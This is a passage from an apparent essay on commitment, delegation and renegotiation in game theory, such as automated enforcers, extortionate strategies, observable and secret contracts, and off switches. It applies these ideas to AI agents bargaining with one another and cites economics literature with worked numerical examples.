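Cooperation can survive this test if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose a player who cheats must cooperate in the next round while the other defects, after which both go back to cooperating. In the punishment round the cheater gets 0 and the victim gets 5, so the victim has no wish to skip it. The cheater gained 2 by cheating and loses 3 a round later, so the punishment deters cheating if δ is at least two thirds. The cheater also has reason to accept the punishment, because refusing would gain it 1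 now but only postpone the round in which it gets 0. In a short companion paper, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that renegotiation-proof cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is possible at the same discount factors as ordinary subgame-perfect cooperation.

In other games, the possibility of renegotiation limits cooperation more. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on quantity can split the full monopoly profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If the firms compete on price, each needs almost a third. In a version of stone-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 in a tie, no renegotiation-proof plan improves on the one-shot equilibrium, which gives each player an average of one third. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a faulty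 step in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general conditions and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

An automated fine removes the temptation to start afresh instead of punishing a breach, because it takes effect even if the players have made up. Since the fine is the punishment, they can resume cooperation immediately. In the stone-paper-scissors game, the players could take turns to win and average one half each. The player whose turn it is to lose could gain 1 by switching to a winning move, but a fine above 1 would deter this.

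The players may still want to cancel the fine. If the fine destroys A's money, A could offer B part of that money to agree to the cancellation, and both would gain. If the fine goes to B, B will not give it up for less than the full amount. So if the players can jointly change the enforcer's instructions, it matters again where the money goes. A later section discusses this problem.

### Committing to a whole strategy

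Repetition also gives a player more ways to use an enforcer that cannot be recalled. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, A could get at most 3 by binding itself to a rule for choosing its move. In a long repeated game, it can bind itself to a demand that covers many rounds. For example, A's enforcer might cooperate in two of every five rounds and defect in the other three as long as B always cooperates, and defect forever if B ever defects. B averages 1.2 by complying and 1 by refusing, so a patient B complies. A averages 4.2, close to the 4⅓ it would get if B were held to the average of 1 that B can guarantee itself.

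William Press and Freeman Dyson found a subtler method that requires memory of only the previous round. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes their description of it as a way to "enforce a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards". Press and Dyson called such strategies *zero-determinant*, after the mathematics in their proof. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) defines the extortionate ones as those that make the extorter's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the other player's surplus.

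With the running payoffs and a multiple of three, A's enforcer could cooperate with the following probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 1/2 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, A's average payoff minus 1 is then three times B's average payoff minus 1, whatever B does. If B always defects, both get 1. If B cooperates at random in half the rounds, A averages 2.56 and B averages 1.52. If B always cooperates, A's enforcer cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, so A averages 3.73 and B averages 1.91. According to *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), B's best reply to such a strategy is to cooperate every round, which gives the extorter more than mutual cooperation would.

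Another zero-determinant strategy, called an equalizer, fixes B's average payoff. If the four probabilities are 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, B averages 2 whether it cooperates, defects or mixes the two. This gives B no reason to cooperate, but it shows how much control a very simple machine can have over another player's payoff.

B can resist extortion if it understands how its own behaviour influences A. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) distinguishes a player with this understanding from one that merely adapts towards higher payoffs and ends up rewarding the extorter. If A fixes its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "goes to lunch", a B that understands its influence faces an ultimatum and can either accept the smaller share or deliberately lower both players' payoffs.

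Tit for tat is one form of sabotage. Against A's strategy it ends in permanent mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each, so A gains nothing from extortion. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) shows that tit for tat is also an efficient defence when the players move one after the other. But it deters A only if A can still change its strategy, or if A knew what B would do before choosing one. Once A has handed the strategy to a machine that nobody can stop, B loses 0.91 a round by playing tit for tat, without changing A's strategy.

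If B has also deployed an extortionate machine, both fixed relationships can hold only if each player gets 1. Extortion is therefore a poor strategy in a population where many others use it.

Evidence on how people respond to extortion is mixed. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, and the generous strategies earned more. The paper disputes that conclusion and suggests that the subjects may not have had enough chance to learn. If so, extortion could work better against a software agent that adjusts to its payoffs over thousands of rounds than against people in a short experiment.

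### Pretending to be a machine

So far B has known whether it faces a machine. If B can't tell, an ordinary player may gain by acting like one. In *Repeated Contests with Commitment* (Barbieri and Serena, 2025), some contestants are automatons that always fight as hard as they can, and each contestant knows its own type but not its rivals'. In the unique symmetric equilibrium, rational contestants also fight all-out in the early rounds, because looking committed intimidates their rivals later.

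In bargaining, the same incentive can cause delay. Suppose A and B each demand three of the four units from the ultimatum game, and neither can tell whether the other is a machine that will never give in. A player who gives in gets 1 at once. A player who waits gets 3 in the next round if the other gives in meanwhile, and otherwise faces the same choice again. With δ at 0.9, waiting is as good as giving in if the other has about a 5.6% chance of giving in each round. If both give in at that rate, each player's expected discounted payoff is only 1, so delay wastes about half of the four units. The standoff then lasts about nine rounds on average, though it never ends if both players are machines.

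### A record built on small stakes

Leskelä doubts that keeping promises at low stakes predicts honesty at high stakes, which would limit the use of a record of kept promises as an alternative to a commitment device. She adds that in a competition for expansion, higher stakes also mean fewer future dealings to protect, because one agent may be able to eliminate the others.

A record of cooperation in ordinary rounds reveals little about what a player will do when the stakes rise. In the running example, with δ at 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18 more to a player than future defection. Defecting in an ordinary round gains it only 2, so even a ruthless player will cooperate while the stakes stay the same. In a single round with stakes twelve times as high, defecting would gain it 24, which is more than the 18 it would lose, so it would defect despite a perfect record. A fine above 6 would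 deter it if the players still expected to meet again. If the winner of that round could eliminate the loser, there would be no future cooperation to lose, and the fine would have to exceed 24.

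## Whether the other side can see and believe the commitment

An enforcer changes the other side's behaviour only if the other side knows about it. An opponent may not know that the enforcer exists, what its instructions are, or how tightly its principal is bound. In the ultimatum game, if A doesn't know that B owns a machine that rejects low offers, A offers 1 and both get nothing. If A knows about the machine but can't read its settings, A has to guess them. If A can read the settings but doesn't know whether B has kept an off switch, A has to guess whether B would use it.

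### Pay contracts that everyone can read

Economists studied much of this long before software agents existed, in work on how owners pay managers. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) modelled owners who choose what to reward their managers for before the managers compete.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs 1 a unit to make, and the price is 13 minus their combined output. If the owners run the firms themselves, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the owner of firm 1 hires a manager whose pay makes her value each unit sold at 3 on top of the profit it brings, and firm 2 sees the contract. The manager produces 6. Firm 2's best response is to cut its output to 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9, leaving aside the manager's salary. The bonus gives firm 1 the output and profit of a Stackelberg leader, although both firms still choose output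 at the same time.

If both owners can write such contracts, they end up worse off. Each sets a bonus of 2.4 per unit, each firm produces 4.8 units, and each owner earns 11.52 instead of 16.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) concluded in *Observable Contracts* that if the delegates' contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.) A sales bonus cannot achieve this, because it makes a manager more aggressive towards every rival, including a cooperative one.

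### Pay contracts that nobody else can read

Most real contracts are private. Suppose firm 2 cannot see the manager's contract but believes that it includes the bonus of 3, and therefore produces 3. The owner of firm 1 would do better by secretly leaving the bonus out. A manager who cared only about profit would produce 4.5, and the firm would earn 20.25, compared with 18 from producing 6. Firm 2 can work this out, so both firms go back to producing 4.

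Katz (1991) argued in *Game-Playing Agents* that, in general, unobservable contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. He added that these conditions typically fail. When they fail, a clause included only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent, and the other side can believe the clause exists because the principal had a reason other than commitment to include it.

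Under Katz's conditions, secret instructions cannot produce cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. They can help in the ultimatum game, because the Nash equilibrium in which A offers 3 lacks only a credible threat to reject a lower offer.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show that a secret contract can make a commitment credible. In their version of the game, the responder may pay to hire a delegate. A "tough" contract pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a "weak" contract pays it only for accepting. The proposer sees whether the responder has hired a delegate but not which contract the delegate has.

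With the payoffs used here, suppose a delegate costs B 0.5 in total. If A thinks the delegate has a tough contract with probability *p*, offering 1 gives A 3(1 − *p*) on average and offering 3 gives it 1, so A offers 3 if *p* is at least two thirds. In one equilibrium, B hires a tough delegate, A offers 3, and B keeps 2.5. B gains nothing by secretly writing a weak contract, because A would still offer 3 and either delegate would accept.

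This is consistent with Katz's result. The secret contract adds no new Nash outcome, because offering 3 and accepting it was already one in the original game. The contract makes that outcome also satisfy backward induction, a stricter test that Katz's result does not cover. A can also see that B has chosen to delegate, whereas in Katz's model the principal cannot play in person.

There is a second equilibrium in which B doesn't hire anyone, because A would assume that any delegate had a weak contract and would offer it 1. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible. B could accept an offer of 1 without help, so paying 0.5 for a delegate who does the same would be pointless. If A sees a delegate, it should conclude that the contract is tough. Under a refinement of equilibrium based on this reasoning, they prove that the principal will always delegate if three conditions hold:

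1. The original game has a Nash outcome that the principal prefers to the subgame-perfect one.
2. The other player's behaviour in that outcome makes sense at every stage.
3. Hiring is cheap enough.

They assume that only one side can delegate and that nobody renegotiates the contract once play has begun.

Their argument holds only if hiring costs something, but not much. An AI agent can start a sub-agent for almost nothing, so A would learn little from seeing that B had started one. If the sub-agent cost B a visible sum, or B gave up something it could otherwise have used, that would be better evidence that the sub-agent had tough instructions.

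### A slightly unreliable view

The other side may see a commitment only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even the slightest error in observing the first mover's choice can destroy the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a small game of this kind, with payoffs in German marks and the leader's payoff listed first.

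| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader holds back | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader does better to hold back, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader expands, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80.

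Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it will treat a report of holding back as an error and give way regardless. But then the leader would do better to hold back and collect 6.40, so it cannot be certain to expand in equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomisation is the one from the simultaneous game, where the leader gets 3.20 and the follower ignores the report. Bagwell proved that the game with an imperfect report and the simultaneous game always have the same equilibria without randomisation, provided the follower never has two equally good replies.

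Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out randomisation. In another equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of holding back is then as likely to be true as false, and the follower responds to it by giving way about 49% of the time. This leaves the leader indifferent between its two moves, with an average payoff of about 4.78. Even with an error rate of 10%, the leader gets 4.60 in the corresponding equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens show that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and they offer a theory of equilibrium selection that selects it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of the reply to games with many players.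 Apart from special cases where payoffs happen to coincide, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives when the noise is small.

Other work limits this reassurance. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) found that almost all of the many learning and evolution models they examined allow the equilibrium in which the leader has no advantage. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found that van Damme and Hurkens's reply fails if the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. A likely reason is that the reply needs a leader who is exactly indifferent, and a supplier can end that indifference by lowering its price slightly. This could matter to an agent that rents its enforcer from a commercial provider.

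Huck and Müller ran the game with students in Berlin, who met a new partner in each of five rounds. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate session of ten rounds, 9 of 11 leaders were expanding by the end. The followers mostly believed the report. They stood firm in only 16 of the 212 cases where it indicated that the leader had expanded, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Bagwell's unravelling requires a follower confident enough in its theory of the leader to disregard the evidence. Few of these students behaved that way, though a software agent that reasons more strictly might.

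### Paying to look

*The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's move makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to incur the cost of checking, so the leader has no reason to follow through on the commitment. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

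Commitment can also regain its value when the follower has something to learn by looking. Morgan's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* compares a follower who can pay to see how hard the leader tried with one who can pay to see how well the leader's effort worked. Commitment loses all its value in the first case, however small the cost of looking, but keeps its full value in the second if the cost is low enough. The follower can deduce the leader's effort without looking, but results depend partly on luck, so looking at them is informative.

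The other side may also see only part of a commitment. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) starts from security games, where an attacker can watch a defender repeatedly and learn how often it takes each action. He then considers an attacker who can observe only some aspects of the defender's actions. An AI agent that runs as many copies is in a similar position to this defender, because outsiders may learn how it usually responds to an offer without learning anything about its principal's power to step in.

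### How tightly the principal is bound

An opponent may have read an enforcer's instructions but not know how easily the principal could back out. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem for promised payments, using a company that borrows from an investor as its main example.

The company offers an interest rate *r*. The investor chooses how much to invest, *i*, at a cost of *i* + *i*²/2, and the investment is worth 2*i* to the company. The company then either repays *i* plus interest of *ri* or defaults, in which case a court gives the company's endowment to the investor. A larger endowment binds the company more tightly because it has more to lose by defaulting.

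If the investor expects repayment, its best choice is to invest an amount equal to the interest rate. The company then earns *r* − *r*², which is highest at a rate of 0.5. A company known to have an endowment of 1 would rather pay the 0.75 it owes at that rate than lose 1, so its offer is credible. A company with an endowment of 0.5 would default at that rate. The highest rate it can credibly offer is about 0.37, at which it owes *r*(1 + *r*) = 0.5.

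Now suppose investors cannot see the company's endowment. If they took an offer of 0.5 as proof of a large endowment, a company with a small one would make the same offer. It would receive 0.5, gain 1 from the investment, default, and lose its endowment of 0.5. It would end up with 0.5, more than the 0.23 it earns by being honest. The company with the large endowment therefore cannot prove what it has by offering 0.5.

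Both companies might offer the same rate, even though only the tightly bound one would repay. Li rules this out with the Intuitive Criterion, a standard test of beliefs in games with private information. Under this test, a player who receives an unexpected offer should disregard any type of opponent that could not gain from making it, whatever the player believed afterward.

His illustration uses a weakly bound company with an endowment of 0.1 and an investor who thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is tightly bound. Both types offer 0.5, the investor puts in 0.2, and the honest type earns 0.1. Suppose the honest type instead offers slightly less than 0.2. An investor sure of repayment would still invest almost 0.2, and the honest type would earn about 0.16 because it pays much less interest. A company that plans to default cares only about the size of the investment, not the interest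 rate, and the investment is now slightly smaller. Only an honest company would gain from the new offer, so the investor should believe it, and the original arrangement is therefore not stable.

The honest company cannot settle at the new rate either, because if that rate reliably attracted an investment of almost 0.2, a weakly bound company with no better alternative would offer it too and then default. Li proves that in every remaining outcome, each company makes an offer that the least bound company would make, and earns what that company would earn if everybody knew its position.

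| | Endowment known to be 0.5 | Endowment known to be 1 | Endowment of 1, hidden, when it might be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Investment | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Company's payoff | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Investor's payoff | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

In this example, the investor loses more from secrecy than the company does. The result does not depend on how likely the weak type is, as long as the investor cannot rule it out. It extends to defaults that destroy value, as when a government agency that refuses to pay a supplier incurs a fine that compensates nobody, though for that case Li considers only equilibria in which the supplier does not randomise. If the offering party prefers no deal to a deal on the weakest type's terms, no type trades, even those that could have traded if their position had been known.

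The theorem depends heavily on the Intuitive Criterion. In the example with an endowment of 0.1, the investor and both types of company would be better off under the arrangement the criterion rejects than under the one it selects. The model also covers only a single deal. Li notes that earlier models of repeated relationships, which select equilibria differently, produced the opposite result.

He concludes that disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. In the debt example, a certificate that the endowment is at least 0.75 helps the tightly bound company as much as full disclosure, while a report that only makes a small endowment less likely does not help it. If a rating agency sorts companies into bands, each company borrows on the terms of the weakest one in its band. For AI agents, this suggests that an agent whose enforcer is almost impossible to recall will get no better terms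 than one with an off switch until the other side can tell them apart.

### What AI agents can show each other

An AI agent that wants others to believe its promise could let them read its code, examine its weights, inspect its training, or rely on a third party's word. These methods differ in how much they reveal about each of the three things an opponent may fail to observe.

| | The enforcer exists | Its instructions | How tightly the principal is bound |
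|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | if the code is the copy that will run | yes, for a short program | only if the reader can see who may change or stop it |
| Examining weights | if these are the weights in use | partly | no |
| Inspecting training | no | as tendencies | no |
| Third-party attestation | yes, at the time of the check | identifies the program | only if the check covers the principal's powers |

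Checking an enforcer by reading its code works best when the program is small. Agent A can check a ten-line program that rejects offers below 3, but A also needs to know that agent B will run that copy and who has the right to replace it.

If the enforcer is a language model, its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Leskelä distinguishes two ways of making such systems understandable. Designers can build a system to be legible, for instance by using fewer parameters or separate modules, or researchers can analyse a finished system to see which inputs influenced it. Legible designs may perform worse. Some researchers argue that so many different models can do a given task that one of them is probably understandable, but Leskelä doubts that this applies to general intelligence. She also thinks that an agent could use a trustworthy module in an underhand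 way. Even an opponent that can interpret a system's decisions in general may not be able to predict what it will do in a particular negotiation, especially if the system is more capable than the opponent.

Testing a model's behaviour is easier than interpreting its weights, but a model might behave differently in the test and in the negotiation. Duclaux and colleagues' result on unnoticed program changes applies here. It is close to a software version of Katz's result, with altered programs in place of secret contracts.

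Access to the training process might help. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one negotiation while the other side watches, which would leave the observer with less to understand. But she cautions that someone still has to enforce the bargain afterwards, and that probably takes a more generally capable agent that nobody has watched in the same way. The observer also can't tell from a training record whether the principal can later replace the delegate.

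A third party can examine a system once and vouch for it to many others, so they don't each have to examine it themselves. Secure hardware can provide a narrower assurance by certifying which program a machine has loaded. Neither makes an opaque model easier to predict, since a certificate that B is running a particular set of weights is only as useful as A's understanding of those weights. By Li's reasoning, the most valuable certificate would simply state that the principal has no key, password or administrator's right that could stop the enforcer.

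Leskelä expects these limits to change. Early advanced systems might be poor at making commitments despite their other abilities, and later ones might redesign themselves to be easier for others to understand because that helps them trade. Until then, she suggests, people may even be better at judging each other's honesty than AI systems are, because people share an evolutionary history and AI systems trained in different ways may lack a similar shared background.

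### Looking away from a threat

All these methods require some cooperation from the party doing the checking. Leskelä therefore thinks that, except for simple machines, threats are harder to make credible than offers of cooperation. The ultimatum game supports part of her claim.

Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has already installed a machine that rejects 1. If A doesn't look, its best choice is to offer 1, which brings it 1.5 on average. If A looks, it can offer 3 when the machine is there and 1 when it isn't, for an average of 2. Looking is therefore worth 0.5 to A at that point.

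But B gains from installing the machine only if A is willing to look. If A looks, B gets 3 with the machine and 1 without it. If A never looks and always offers 1, B gets 0 with the machine and 1 without it. Refusing to look therefore protects A only if B knows about the refusal in advance and believes that A will keep it up even when A suspects a threat. The refusal is itself a commitment, and A may find it hard to prove.

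The cost of looking explains the exception for simple machines. In this example, A would pay at most 0.5 to look, and a proper audit of a neural network could easily cost more than the whole bargain is worth. Inspecting a simple machine takes only a glance, which A may find hard to avoid.

In other respects, threats need less verification than promises, because a successful threat never has to be carried out, while a successful promise has to be kept. If A is going to offer 3 anyway, B loses nothing by having the machine, provided it was free. So B installing the machine and A giving in is still an equilibrium when A cannot observe the machine or observes it with noise, though so is B having no machine and A offering 1. In the prisoner's dilemma where B moves first and A uses an enforcer to promise to match B's move, A gets 3 with the enforcer and 5 without it if B is going to cooperate anyway.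 If B could not check, A would leave the enforcer out, and B, expecting this, would defect.

The same difference limits Li's theorem to promises. In his model, the temptation to renege arises after the other side has done what the principal wanted. A principal whose threat succeeds never faces that temptation. If A is at least two thirds sure that the machine is real and irrevocable, A gives in, and B collects 3 whether or not it could have switched the machine off. Uncertainty about who is bound makes reliable promisers do as badly as the least reliable, but it can let bluffers do as well as those who mean their threats.

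A large enough threat can make a target give in even on weak evidence that the threat is real. The two-thirds threshold comes from the payoffs of the ultimatum game, where giving in means losing 2 of the 3 units A hoped to keep. Someone facing a demand for 1 and a threatened loss of 10 does better to give in if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 10%.

Extortion also depends on a promise, since the victim has to believe that paying will prevent the harm. The victim has every reason to help verify this promise, and an extorter who cannot prove it may collect nothing. Leskelä suggests that a jointly built system for verifying commitments could include a rule against aggression, to prevent its use for extortion. The rule would be in the participants' interest on average, but it would not stop an extorter whose machine is simple enough for the target to understand without the system.

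## When the principal can revoke or renegotiate

A machine that rejects low offers helps B only if A expects B to leave it running. Once A has offered 1, though, B would rather take the 1 than let its own machine refuse it. The main objection to delegated threats builds on this:

1. Carrying out the threat costs the principal something (one unit, in B's case).
2. Once the opponent has defied the threat, the principal and anyone else who controls the enforcer do better by dropping it.
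3. They can drop it before the enforcer acts.
4. The opponent foresees all this.
5. The threat therefore deters nobody, and A offers 1.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that a fixed contract with a third party can change the outcome of a game by committing a player to act against its own interest at some point. If play reached that point, the player and the third party could share a gain by replacing the contract. If nothing prevents them from doing so, only subgame-perfect outcomes are possible, whether or not the opponent can read the contract. A delegated threat can therefore work only if something keeps the player and the third party from renegotiating.

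### How well the off switch works and what it costs

Suppose B tries to revoke the machine's instructions after every low offer and succeeds with probability *p*. By offering 1, A gets 3 if B succeeds and 0 if B fails, or 3*p* on average. By offering 3, A gets 1. A therefore makes the low offer when *p* exceeds one third.

| Chance that revocation succeeds | A's average payoff from offering 1 | A's best offer | B's average payoff |
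|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An off switch that works 40% of the time is worse for B than one that always works, because A makes the low offer and the machine usually rejects it. If B can't get the chance that the switch works down to a third, B would do better without the machine.

The threshold depends on the stakes, as it does with doubts about whether a threat is real. A large threat can therefore work even if its maker would probably manage to cancel it.

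Now suppose revocation always works but costs B something. If the cost is above 1, revoking would leave B worse off than letting the machine reject an offer of 1, so B leaves the machine alone and A offers 3. If the cost is 0.6, B revokes, A offers 1, and B ends up with 0.4. A cost can also preserve the commitment when the off switch works too often for the commitment to hold without one. If each attempt costs 0.5 and succeeds 40% of the time, trying brings B only 0.4 on average, which is less than the cost, so B doesn't try.

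A cost of revoking makes a commitment credible only if nobody can waive it. Suppose B must pay the machine's operator 1.5 to stop the machine from rejecting a low offer. If A offers 1, B would refuse to pay that much, and the operator would get nothing. B and the operator would both gain if the operator cut the fee to 0.5, so A can expect a discount and offer 1.

### Penalties the principal wants to impose

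The principal loses nothing by carrying out some penalties, which makes them warnings in Schelling's sense. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models a firm whose pricing algorithm can react to a rival before the rival can change its price again. The rival cares only about its current profit. If the rival charges the price the firm wants, the algorithm keeps the firm's own price high. Otherwise, the algorithm quickly undercuts the rival. In each period, the firm has some chance of being able to rewrite the algorithm.

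Even this imperfect commitment can raise prices so far that the firm earns more than its share of what the two firms could earn by colluding, and customers can end up worse off than under collusion. In the main version of the model, the algorithm punishes the rival by charging the price that is most profitable for the firm at that moment, so the firm has no reason to call off the punishment. It needs the commitment to keep its promise of a high price when the rival complies, because it is tempted to abandon that price. Without commitment from one period to the next, a firm that could react instantly would make its best reply to the rival's price.

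A principal may also carry out a threat at a loss for the sake of later bargains. Suppose B will play the ultimatum game with a series of partners who can see what its machine has done. Letting the machine reject an offer of 1 costs B 1 now, but B then gets 3 instead of 1 in each later game, which is worthwhile if B's discount factor is above one third. But B could build the same reputation by rejecting the offer itself, so it gains little from using the machine.

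### A third party that cannot see the offer

Dropping a threat may require someone else's consent, and that person may not know that consenting is in their interest. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, A makes an offer that B accepts or rejects. Before the game, B signs a contract with a neutral third party. The third party sees B's reply but never learns what A offered, so payments under the contract can depend only on the reply.

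Suppose the third party wants 0.5 for taking part. B agrees to pay the third party 0.5 if B accepts A's offer, and the third party agrees to pay B 0.5 if B rejects the offer. If A offers 3, B accepts and keeps 2.5. If A offers 1, B gets 0.5 whether it accepts or rejects, and in equilibrium it rejects. A therefore offers 3.

If A offered 1 anyway, B and the third party could jointly gain 1 by agreeing on new terms under which B accepts. B would benefit only if it paid the third party less than 0.5. But B would also like to pay less after an offer of 3, when the third party can expect its full 0.5. The third party cannot tell which offer A has made. In the equilibrium, it assumes that A offered 3 and refuses the new terms, so the threat remains credible. Gerratana and Koçkesen find that this equilibrium also survives the Intuitive Criterion, the test of beliefs behind Li's theorem.

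This protection disappears if anyone can verify A's offer later. B could then propose a lower payment that applies only if A offered 1, and the third party could safely agree. A public record of offers, such as a blockchain might provide, would therefore make this kind of threat easier to renegotiate.

Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (2008), an earlier version of the work, credits Katz with first showing that a renegotiable threat can survive in the ultimatum game. It also shows in detail how such a threat fails in the battle of the sexes, a game in which A and B want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. A chooses first, and the table lists A's payoff first.

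| | B goes to A's event | B goes to B's event |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to A's event | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to B's event | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without a commitment, A goes to its own event and B follows. B would like to commit to its own event whatever A does, because A would then go there too. Suppose B delegates its choice to an agent, who collects B's payoff from the game and pays B a sum that depends only on which event the agent chooses. The contract sets this payment at 2 for B's event to give B the full benefit. The payment for A's event must be at least 3, or the agent would follow A there.

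If A goes to its own event anyway, the agent collects nothing from the game and owes B 2. The agent can then offer B a flat 2.5 for permission to choose either event. B doesn't know where A went, but the old contract would give it only 2 either way, so it accepts. The agent joins A, collects 1 and pays 2.5, which reduces its loss from 2 to 1.5. A foresees this renegotiation, so it goes to its own event despite the threat.

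In the ultimatum game, B replies differently to the two offers, so the third party needs to know what A offered before it can judge new terms. In the battle of the sexes, however, the agent's instructions are to do the same thing whatever A does, so B knows what it would get under the old contract and can judge a new one without any information about A.

Gerratana and Koçkesen consider games in which a higher move by A makes a higher reply more attractive to B. In these games, a contract that cannot mention A's move can support only the Nash equilibria in which B's reply never falls as A's move rises, even if nobody can renegotiate the contract.

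### Private information and secret changes

Renegotiation can also fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont in which a firm signs a contract with a labour union to deter a competitor from entering its market. The competitor sees the contract and decides whether to enter. The firm then privately learns something that affects its profits, and the union offers it a new contract. Dewatripont found that the original contract can still deter entry.

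A version of the ultimatum game shows how this can happen. Suppose B needs a keeper's permission to stop its machine, and the keeper names a price that B can take or leave. After a low offer, B learns whether accepting is worth 1 to it, which has a 30% chance, or only 0.2, but the keeper doesn't. The keeper earns almost 0.3 on average by asking for slightly less than 1, which B pays 30% of the time, and less by asking for slightly under 0.2, which B always pays. It therefore asks for the higher price, and B stops the machine only 30% of the time. A would average 0.9 by offering 1, so it offers 3 and keeps 1. The threat works even though B and the keeper would always gain by agreeing on some price.

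Gerratana and Koçkesen also mention a 1993 model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which the player and the third party cannot transfer payoffs to each other. In some games, contracts then still commit the player even if the parties can renegotiate them. A keeper that would lose by cancelling a threat will refuse to do so if B cannot compensate it.

An opponent may see the original contract but not know whether the parties have since changed it. If the parties could freely rewrite it in secret, it would be no more convincing than a contract that was secret from the start.

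Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied this problem in a 1995 model, which Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise. A principal publicly offers its agent a contract, which the two may then secretly renegotiate. Next, the agent learns information that affects payoffs and decides whether to quit. If it stays, it chooses its move at the same time as the outside party, which is also a principal-agent pair.

The public contract may or may not have value as a commitment, depending on whether a higher move by one side makes the other want to move higher too, as often happens with prices, or lower, as often happens with output. It also depends on whether each side's move helps or harms the other. An announcement can therefore be worth something even if the opponent knows the parties may have changed the terms.

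### A machine has no consent to withhold

Most of these obstacles depend on another party having interests of its own. The third party in the ultimatum game refuses new terms because it might lose money, and the keeper holds out for a higher price. A program that rejects low offers has no such interests, so it cannot suspect B of lying about A's offer or demand a share of what B would gain by accepting.

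Whether an automated enforcer makes B's threat credible depends on whether B keeps control of it. If B can stop the machine in time and with little loss, the threat fails as soon as A knows this. If B cannot stop it, even by paying someone else to, the threat is stronger than one that depends on a human agent, because B has nobody to persuade or bribe. A lack of time can be enough to make the threat credible, as it was for Schelling's purchaser with the absent board. A machine that rejects an offer within a second may leave its principal no time to intervene.

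An administrator with a password or a company that hosts the program may still control it. The theory of renegotiation then applies to whoever has that control. An administrator who can see that A has offered 1 can safely sell B permission to accept it, but one who never learns what A offered might refuse, as in Gerratana and Koçkesen's ultimatum game. A later section covers technical ways to ensure that no one controls the program.

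### Contracts that either side can leave for a price

A machine that nobody can stop will carry out its instructions even when circumstances have changed. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed a compromise for automated negotiators, in which either party can leave a contract at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. A higher penalty makes the commitment stronger.

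The usual alternative is to list the future events that would change each side's obligations. Sandholm and Lesser point out that the parties may not know all the relevant events, and that there can be too many combinations to manage. If only one agent can observe an event, it may also lie about whether the event happened. An exit penalty avoids these problems because each agent decides when leaving is worth the penalty.

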